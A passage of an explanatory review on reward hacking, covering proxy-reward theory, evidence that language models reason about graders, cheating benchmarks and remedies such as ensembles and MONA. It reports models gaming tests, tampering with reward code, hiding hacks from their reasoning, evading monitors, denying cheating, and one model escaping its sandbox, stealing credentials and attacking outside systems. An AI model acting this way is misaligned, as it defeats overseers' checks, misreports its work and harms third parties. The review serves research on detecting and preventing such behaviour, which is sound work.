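The occupancy penalty prevented hacking in all four tasks and achieved most of the possible improvement in two of them, but little in the epidemic task. These results use the penalty strength that worked best in each case. A designer who can't measure the intended return would have to choose the strength another way, although the χ² occupancy penalty worked reasonably well over a wide range of strengths.

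The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement on the reference policy, because the right-hand side of the formula may never rise above zero. Calculating it also requires an estimate of r, which depends on having some information about the intended reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition but trains against a set of sufficiently correlated rewards.

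### Small errors in a learned reward

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on a set of examples. A low average doesn't limit the harm from optimising the model, because the agent can choose behaviour that the set barely covers. Suppose a reward model overrates one behaviour by 10 points, and that behaviour appears in one example in 10,000. The mistake adds only 0.001 points to the average error, but a policy that always behaves this way is overrated by 10 points.

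Cross and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. They assume developers can guarantee that a proxy differs from the intended reward by more than a small tolerance in only a small fraction of cases. If the possible states of the world form a continuous range, then however small the tolerance and the fraction, some proxy meets this guarantee and is still catastrophic, meaning that optimising it without limit drives the intended reward to its lowest possible value. They construct such a proxy by adding a spike to the intended reward at the worst state. The spike is narrow enough to meet the guarantee but tall enough to be the proxy's highest point.

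One example of the finite version is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Sending both trains straight on is best, and turning both makes them crash. A proxy that gives the right value to three of the four settings but the highest value to the crash is wrong in 25% of cases. With 20 switches and more than a million settings, a single mistake of this kind would affect less than one case in a million.

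Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike is not a natural error and that their theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Calculating that likelihood would require knowing which proxies a training process tends to produce.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the harm. Fluri and colleagues (2025), in a theoretical study of learned rewards, use normalised regret:

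normalised regret = (best return − achieved return) / (best return − worst return)

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) that regret doesn't show whether an agent has done harm. In the first table of this section, a robot that does nothing has a normalised regret of (4 − 0) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, although it leaves the house as it was. They suggest comparing the agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. They judge whether a loss is catastrophic by comparing it with the loss from replacing the present world with one unrelated to what people want, such as a Minecraft city turned into random blocks.

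### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty's ability to limit the damage from reward model errors depends on how common extreme errors are. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true quality of an answer plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

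If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average proxy reward by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from the starting policy as close to zero as you like. It does this by rarely giving a hugely overrated answer and otherwise behaving as before. In the table, the policy gives answers with errors above t with probability 1/t, which adds at least about 1 to its average proxy reward. The starting policy gives such answers with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

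| Error threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, the KL penalty for the same gain in proxy reward shrinks almost to zero as the policy exploits more extreme errors. The policy's usual answers hardly change, so true quality doesn't improve. With a light tail, extreme errors are so rare before optimisation that the KL penalty for making them more common doesn't disappear.

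Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise average true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The bell-curve errors in Gao and colleagues' simplest case are of this kind.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two public reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and gained less than 0.03 in reward, too little to justify the divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and the models were small by current standards.

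A reward model with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe if those errors depend on quality. Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors and quality were not independent. For example, the features that earn undeserved reward may also make an answer worse. Kwa and colleagues also note that the failing policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and ordinary training might not find them. Capping the reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure but can create new errors. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid very large losses.

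### Do worst-case results matter in practice?

Most of these theorems show that a bad policy or a bad proxy exists, not that training will find it, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Their definition also counts disagreements between the proxy and the intended reward that hardly matter, such as when a complex policy has a low proxy return and a high intended return. A reward for washing dishes would undervalue solving climate change, but this matters little because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future definitions should account for how likely an agent is to encounter each policy.

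Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, take a step in this direction by studying which errors affect training. They compare an agent trained on a proxy with one trained on the true reward, where the two rewards differ only on certain answers. The two policies stay within a distance ε of each other throughout training time T if

starting probability of those answers ≤ 2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

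Here Δ is the largest error and B is the maximum size of an answer's numerical features. A reward model can therefore be badly wrong about very unlikely answers without affecting a short training run. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that tricks with low exposure didn't take hold. But when B is 1, each extra unit of training time divides the permitted probability by about 22,000, so the guarantee soon becomes useless. The proof also assumes a simplified policy, a single request and exact calculations of how to improve the reward.

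Some errors in a proxy reward even help the agent learn. Shang and colleagues show that an agent can get stuck on a mediocre answer it already gives often, because the answer earns more than average and so becomes still more common. A proxy that wrongly gives this answer a low reward can push the agent towards better answers sooner.

A hackable proxy can therefore be useful if training stops in time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for a broad class of methods, including some that choose among several sampled answers, the true reward either keeps moving in the same direction as optimisation gets stronger or reverses direction exactly once. When it rises and then falls, there is a single best stopping point.

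Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about an agent's abilities when rewards depend only on outcomes and most outcomes are worth far less to people than the present state of the world. A robot with an untrained controller will probably fall over whatever its reward, but a highly capable one can reach extreme outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, the capable robot causes a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting its abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

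Neither result shows where the limit is. Designers can't find it from the proxy return, so they need other evidence about the intended reward to know when to stop. For the most capable agents, they need that evidence before the damage is done, and the sudden drops in intended reward that Pan and colleagues found suggest that smaller agents may not provide it.

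## Do agents stumble on exploits or look for them?

Proofs that harmful high-scoring policies exist don't explain how an agent would find one. The boat that circled the lagoon seems to have found its exploit by accident. Some early turns happened to hit targets, and training made such turns more likely until the boat was going in circles. A language model can find exploits more directly, because it can read a task, work out how someone will probably score it, and aim for the score. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a shift from older systems, which usually found exploits by accident, to recent models, which often reason about how they are evaluated and then act on that reasoning.

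### Reward as a maker of habits

In the most common training methods, reward is just a number that the algorithm uses to make the agent's recent choices more or less likely. The agent needn't observe the number or have any notion of it. Critics therefore object to the common description of a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximise reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements as it works, so the reward strengthens the processing that led it to put the rubbish in the bin. If the robot later gets a chance to press the button itself, training won't have strengthened any tendency to do so, because it has never been rewarded for acting to get the button pressed. If it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing the button, its tendency to clear rubbish also gives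 it a reason not to.

Selecting agents for the reward they collect doesn't necessarily make them want reward, even though wanting it should help them collect the most. Training also favours whatever went along with reward. If all the bins stood in a blue room, training would favour seeking out blue rooms too. Similarly, evolution favoured animals that left many descendants, yet people mostly don't organise their lives around having as many as possible.

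This argument is compatible with reward hacking. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera didn't need any concept of an evaluator to learn that behaviour. But the argument implies that an exploit is a habit like any other, which the agent repeats in situations resembling those where it earned reward. Early evidence on tampering was consistent with this. For Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks it could exploit, then gave it a chance to rewrite the program that computed its reward. The model rewrote it in far fewer than 1% of trials.

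### Working out what the grader wants

The habit argument is weaker for language models, as its defenders now concede. The robot starts training without a concept of reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders. Even on its first attempt, it can consider what the grader will check, and if this raises the score, training strengthens that reasoning.

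Training on many kinds of task should further strengthen reward-seeking, which means choosing actions by reasoning about what the grader will reward. Such reasoning can help on any task, while a trick for solving mazes helps only in mazes. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

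Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests and so hacks its reward without thinking about a grader. However, a reward-seeker with a good grader may never hack.

The two explanations predict different behaviour once such a coding model leaves its training tasks.

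| New situation | If skipping tests is a habit | If the model is reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping tests still works | Skips them | Skips them |
| Skipping no longer works, but another exploit does | Tries skipping, or works honestly | Looks for the other exploit |
| The model learns that the grader now penalises skipping | Keeps skipping until further training | Stops |
| Nobody is grading | Keeps skipping | Hard to predict, since it has nothing to aim for |

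Model families differ in how readily they carry hacking over to new problems. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 program-graded coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Models from the Qwen family learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. Fine-tuning them on some exploits made them better at others only if the prompt asked for hacking. Models from the GPT-OSS family carried the tendency over to new problems much more readily.

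### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues based their study, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, on the third row of the table. They wanted to see whether changing a model's belief about its grader would change its behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because models can recognise the statement as a test, so the researchers changed the belief by further training.

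1. A language model writes thousands of news articles, memos and textbook pages set in an imaginary world. In this world, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code, for instance, while users prefer single ones.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers compare their choices:

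grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A model told only the grader's preference might infer that users share it, and follow it in order to serve them. The researchers saw models make this kind of inference in early trials. Setting the two preferences against each other removes that explanation. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

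They then tested checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader against users and developers more often as training went on. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

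| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A simple habit of finishing tasks at any cost can't explain the late checkpoint's results, because both copies would have shown it. The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87% of the time even before reading any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, and it then usually left the task unfinished.

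Reward hacking also seems to increase reward-seeking. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. A Kimi K2.5 model that had learned hacking less thoroughly changed much less.

This is the best evidence so far that training can produce reward-seeking, but the o3 checkpoints came from one training run, and users never had access to models without safety training. The method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

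The grader in the documents was a program that scores code, so the study doesn't show whether models trained on human feedback reason about their raters. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model could rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in coding tasks. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) came closer to human feedback by training a model to exploit the biases of reward models used in RLHF and to conceal that it does so. This shows that a model can act on knowledge of what a reward model favours. But they created the behaviour deliberately, so it isn't evidence that ordinary RLHF produces it.

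### From cheating on tests to worse conduct

If a model learns a general lesson from cheating, such as that the score matters more than the instructions, it may misbehave beyond the tasks where it cheated. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that this had happened in its own production coding environments. Programs graded the models' work, and the prompts or earlier training documents described ways to fool these graders. As the models learned to use these exploits, they also began to misbehave in settings unlike the training tasks. In some cases their written reasoning was misaligned even though the final answer looked safe.

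In a later Anthropic experiment, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a large model in 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, which the model in Anthropic's 2024 study had almost never done.

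Hacker-Opus behaved well in evaluations that had no clear grader or where misbehaving could not raise its score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or gain reward beyond the current task, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. These findings fit reward-seeking better than a general turn towards bad behaviour. However, the researchers chose environments with known flaws, so the experiment shows what can happen when a developer makes little effort to remove exploits, not what normally happens.

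Some of this spread can happen without reinforcement learning. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes GPT-4.1 models that learned from written examples of harmless hacks, without a grader. The researchers had removed conversations that contained harmful advice, but the models still misbehaved in other ways. They tried to cheat in 94% of chess games, even when the prompt didn't suggest it.

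None of these experiments rewarded a model with human ratings. The nearest comparison is Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned from simulated users' ratings to single out people who could be swayed. Learning to fool test programs can lead to wider misconduct, but it is still unknown whether learning to please human raters does too.

### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

Anthropic's 2025 study also tested inoculation prompting, which adds a sentence permitting hacking to the training prompts. Rewarding an exploit that the instructions forbid or don't mention teaches the model that defying its developers earns reward. If the instructions allow the exploit, using it no longer defies the developers, so rewarding it is less likely to teach the model to misbehave elsewhere. The training still rewards hacking, and the added sentence is meant to limit what else the model learns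 from it.

In Anthropic's study, giving the model permission to hack reduced the spread from hacking to other misconduct. Højmark and colleagues describe the technique as a partial remedy and cite later work in which undesirable behaviour still spread. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested the effect at the UK's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A reader discussing their results noted that the prompt asking the model to hack had led to the most misalignment on average, apparently the opposite of Anthropic's finding. But most of the misalignment rates were low and the error bars were wide, so this is weak evidence against the technique.

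In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on hard programming problems, using a test program that the models could fool. The prompts described three exploits and ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. Prohibition delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, and models trained under it often left their hacks out of their written reasoning or presented them as legitimate. One of these models could still identify the exploits as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

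### Catching an exploit from another agent

An agent can also copy an exploit from another agent, which requires neither luck nor reasoning about the grader. Hu and colleagues tested this with models that had not been through their hacking experiment. They gave each new model 3, 5 or 10 programs that a trained model had written for other problems and that had passed the weak test. The new model then wrote its own program. The researchers counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one.

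| Model reading the examples | Hacks after 3 examples | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |

The examples came from a 14-billion-parameter model that was far weaker than most of its imitators. Its preferred exploit looked like ordinary testing code that another programmer might reuse. A second trained model favoured an exploit with no apparent connection to solving the problem, and others copied that exploit much less often. Some of the copying may therefore have been careless rather than deliberate. On hard problems, hacking sometimes continued down a chain of agents after the original hacker had left. In one series of chains, hacking became more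 common as the comments justifying the exploit became more persuasive.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models, again graded by an automated check. After being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no shared work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

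The labels on the cheats help separate imitation from reward-seeking. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most still copied one labelled as rejected. The difference suggests that the agents gave some weight to whether a cheat would pass, but an agent consistently seeking reward should have been wary of one that had just been rejected.

Both studies examine how agents behave after reading one another's work, without further training, so their findings apply to human feedback only indirectly. A company that trains a new chatbot on an older one's answers could pass on habits that pleased raters, much as OpenAI's later models inherited the goblin habit.

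### How often do the newest models cheat?

In early December 2026, news sites reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The numbers come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

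| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places among the 20 tested. Google's models varied widely, which suggests that a high rate isn't a fixed result of one company's methods.

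Cheating on this benchmark includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. The cause could have been reward-seeking, a bad habit or carelessness, and the cheating rate doesn't distinguish between them. The benchmark measures how agents carry out set tasks, not how they behave when a person's approval is the reward.

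Older models from the same two companies had cheated more often in a different test. In July 2026, AISI tested five of them on security tasks and counted breaches of the rules, such as searching online for answers or attacking systems outside the task. Rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Constantin (2026) adds in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. These tasks are too different from Gray Swan's for the two sets of rates to show a trend.

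### Less cheating, or less visible cheating?

A test records only the cheating that it detects:

observed rate = actual rate × share of cheating detected

Suppose a test finds cheating in 8% of an old model's runs and 0.8% of a new one's. If it catches 80% of the cheating by both models, the actual rate has fallen from 10% to 1%. But if it catches 80% of the old model's cheating and only 10% of the new model's, the actual rate has fallen from 10% to 8%.

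Much of the decline is probably real, because developers can remove its cause by finding and repairing the environments that reward exploits. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from its initial training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had left a lot of room for improvement, with the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard setup.

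Sceptics doubt that OpenAI fixed the failures and that it measured them reliably. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI had little time to correct such serious failures, because the two models came out less than two months apart and probably had similar training. That is a guess about OpenAI's methods, and fixing faulty graders may not take long. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* raises a stronger objection. Astra can keep incriminating material out of its written reasoning and can evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks, and a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better is more worrying than its record suggests. This objection applies to OpenAI's count of flags if the count depends on monitoring that Astra can evade.

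Other evidence shows that detection can fail. AISI found that neither questioning a model nor reading its reasoning catches all of its cheating. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment behind its models' 2026 security incidents. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways.

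Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, has long warned that training AI systems on what is easy to measure can teach them to score well without doing what people want. Low cheating rates don't fully rule this out, because a model that aims for high scores would also try to do well on a test for cheating if it recognised one.

However, no result could count as good news if a low rate of cheating were always taken to show that models hide it. Some tests avoid part of this problem by not relying on a model's honesty. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted exploits in coding tasks so that a program could detect when an agent used one, without a human inspector or an AI judge. A model can't hide such a cheat by leaving it out of its reasoning, but it could still recognise the test and behave better than usual, or use an exploit that nobody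 planted. Low rates on tests like this are good evidence that a model uses the planted exploits less, but they reveal little about exploits that nobody has thought of.

Planting an exploit is harder when the grader is a person. A researcher can check whether a program really passed its tests, but a user who believes a false answer has no reason to report it. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automatic classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 9.1% as sycophancy. The complaints are unverified and include only behaviour that somebody noticed.

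## Which remedies reduce reward hacking, and at what cost?

Developers deal with most reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer encourages that behaviour, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls patching. Patching can't fix an exploit that nobody notices, and by the time someone does notice, the agent has already learned it. Other remedies are meant to find exploits earlier, discount doubtful rewards, remove the agent's reasons to plan towards approval, or help the teacher judge. Each closes only some of the gaps between what the teacher wants and what the agent learns.

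### Showing the teacher behaviour that hasn't happened yet

Continuing feedback corrects a reward model after the agent has begun to exploit it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed ReQueST, a method that searches for exploits before the agent begins to use them.

1. A program learns from recorded behaviour to predict how the environment responds to each action, which gives it a rough simulator.
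2. It uses the simulator to invent short stretches of behaviour, and the teacher labels each moment good, neutral or unsafe.
3. It refits the reward model to the labels and invents new behaviour, until the teacher is satisfied with what the model rates highly and poorly.
4. Only then does an agent act in the real environment.

The program searches for the behaviour that the reward model rates highest, which exposes exploits, and the behaviour it rates lowest, which reveals dangers that rarely arise in ordinary practice. It also searches for behaviour on which several reward models disagree and behaviour unlike anything the teacher has labelled.

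In one test, an agent had to cross a flat map to a goal and avoid a trap. The goal lay up and to the right of the starting point, and the reward model wrongly gave high reward for going even further in that direction. ReQueST's highest-rated behaviour therefore put the agent in the far corner. The simulated teacher labelled this neutral, and the model then gave its highest rewards at the goal. The finished reward model identified every unsafe state, although the agent had not visited any during training. Reward models trained only on real behaviour had not learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time when they started near it.

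The researchers designed this test to favour invented behaviour by starting the finished agent somewhere new. When the agent started in its usual place, ReQueST did no better than learning from real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. Leaving out the highest-rated behaviour didn't reduce the reward model's accuracy on this map, apparently because the other kinds of query made up for its absence.

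Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena so that the program could learn to simulate it. Drawing curves to show how much reward each moment of a clip deserved took another 10 hours.

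The resulting agent ate two apples on average. An agent trained on the true score by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of which happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring.

The contractors' curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues foresaw this and programmed a large bonus for apples that disappeared at close range. ReQueST can find errors in the reward model, but this error was in what the researchers had asked people to reward. The method also needs a good simulator and a teacher who recognises danger on sight. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't recognise.

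### Discounting rewards that are uncertain

No teacher can label every exploit, so some methods use pessimism, which means discounting rewards that the model is unsure about. Suppose two answers have almost the same predicted reward, but the prediction for the slightly higher one is much less certain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that the more certain answer is the more reasonable choice, whereas ordinary RLHF picks the one with the higher predicted reward.

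The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to fit several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: use the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty could be one standard deviation of the scores, for example.

| Answer | Scores from three reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
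|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Fools one model | 3, 4, 14 | 7 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

Averaging still ranks the answer that one reward model overrates above the sound answer, while the two pessimistic rules do not. No rule rejects the answer that all three models overrate.

Taking the lowest score from several reward models also requires their scores to be comparable. Training on comparisons fixes only the difference between two answers' scores, so one model can score every answer to a request 5 points higher than another does, and the lowest score then means little. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by pushing the two scores in each training pair to add up to roughly zero.

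In one study, researchers pretrained five language models from different random starting points and fitted each to the same human preferences five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test examples, but when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time. Ensembles of five reward models produced better policies than single reward models did, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble generally worked less well than other ways of combining the scores.

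Pretraining five models takes a lot of computing power. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes an ensemble that needs less, in which one network has several output layers and the agent receives the lowest score. But the members of this ensemble have more in common than separately pretrained models do. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes penalising answers whose internal features are unlike those of answers from the imitation stage, instead of using an ensemble.

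In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), the agent discounts a reward not only when its own value estimates differ but also when the people rating its behaviour disagree. This reduced reward hacking in simple grid worlds by up to 93.6%. However, the raters were simulated, and the method assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is highest. It can also make an agent pass up good behaviour that is unfamiliar or that people value differently.

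### Why several reward models can share a mistake

Singha's assumption fails when all the judges are confidently wrong in the same way. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for general quality, and chatbots overused stock answer formats. The ensembles didn't prevent this because their members made similar errors. The members had different random starting points but learned from the same preference data, so they could all learn the same misleading pattern.

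Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly shared errors limit an ensemble. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Averaging the scores of five judges whose errors are uncorrelated reduces the error variance to 20% of a single judge's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce it only to 60%, and a hundred reduce it to 50.5%, about the same as two independent judges would.

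Measuring how much judges disagree doesn't reveal the errors they share. Suppose every judge gives 2 undeserved points to answers with a confident tone. Their scores would be the same if confident answers really were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing in the judges' scores can distinguish these two cases, so developers need outside evidence, such as an answer key. If the outside evidence is one stronger judge, random errors in its scores will look like an error that all the others share. A second reference would solve this if its errors were independent of the first's, but that is unlikely when the two are closely related language models.

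Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Ensembles therefore help most with accidental differences between reward models and least with mistakes in the feedback that all the models learned from.

### Rewarding a step for its promise, not its results

Some exploits take several steps, each of which may look harmless. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds them because it gives early steps credit for rewards that arrive later. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) removes that credit.

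1. The agent takes one step, such as writing tests for a program.
2. The teacher judges how useful the step seems for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out.
3. Training reinforces the step according to this approval and any immediate reward. It ignores everything that happens later, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

Knox and Stone's most successful early agents were short-sighted, like MONA's. MONA also requires the teacher to supply the foresight the agent lacks.

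Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that first wrote tests for a coding problem and then code to pass them. The model earned reward for correct tests, even trivial ones. The made-up rewards below illustrate the difference.

| First step | Reward now | Later reward for the code | Total in ordinary training | What MONA counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
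| Write trivial tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The teacher in this example doesn't notice that the second set of tests is trivial. MONA doesn't penalise trivial tests either, but unlike ordinary training, it gives the model no reason to switch to them. In the experiment, models with ordinary training learned to write trivial tests and earned more of the measured reward, but models trained with MONA did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

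In another task, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used this tone to decide. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. After training with MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

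The third task was a simple grid world in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then get rewarded for pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original study's released data. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, these rates were 0% and 99.9%.

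### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA learns only strategies whose value the teacher can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move, because nobody would have approved of it. The researchers therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose exploits people can usually still detect and patch. They developed it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

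MONA also doesn't help with exploits that take a single step. A chatbot that flatters a user earns approval at once, as does a coding agent that copies the expected test results into its program. The method removes an incentive that training would otherwise create, but a model may still hack for other reasons.

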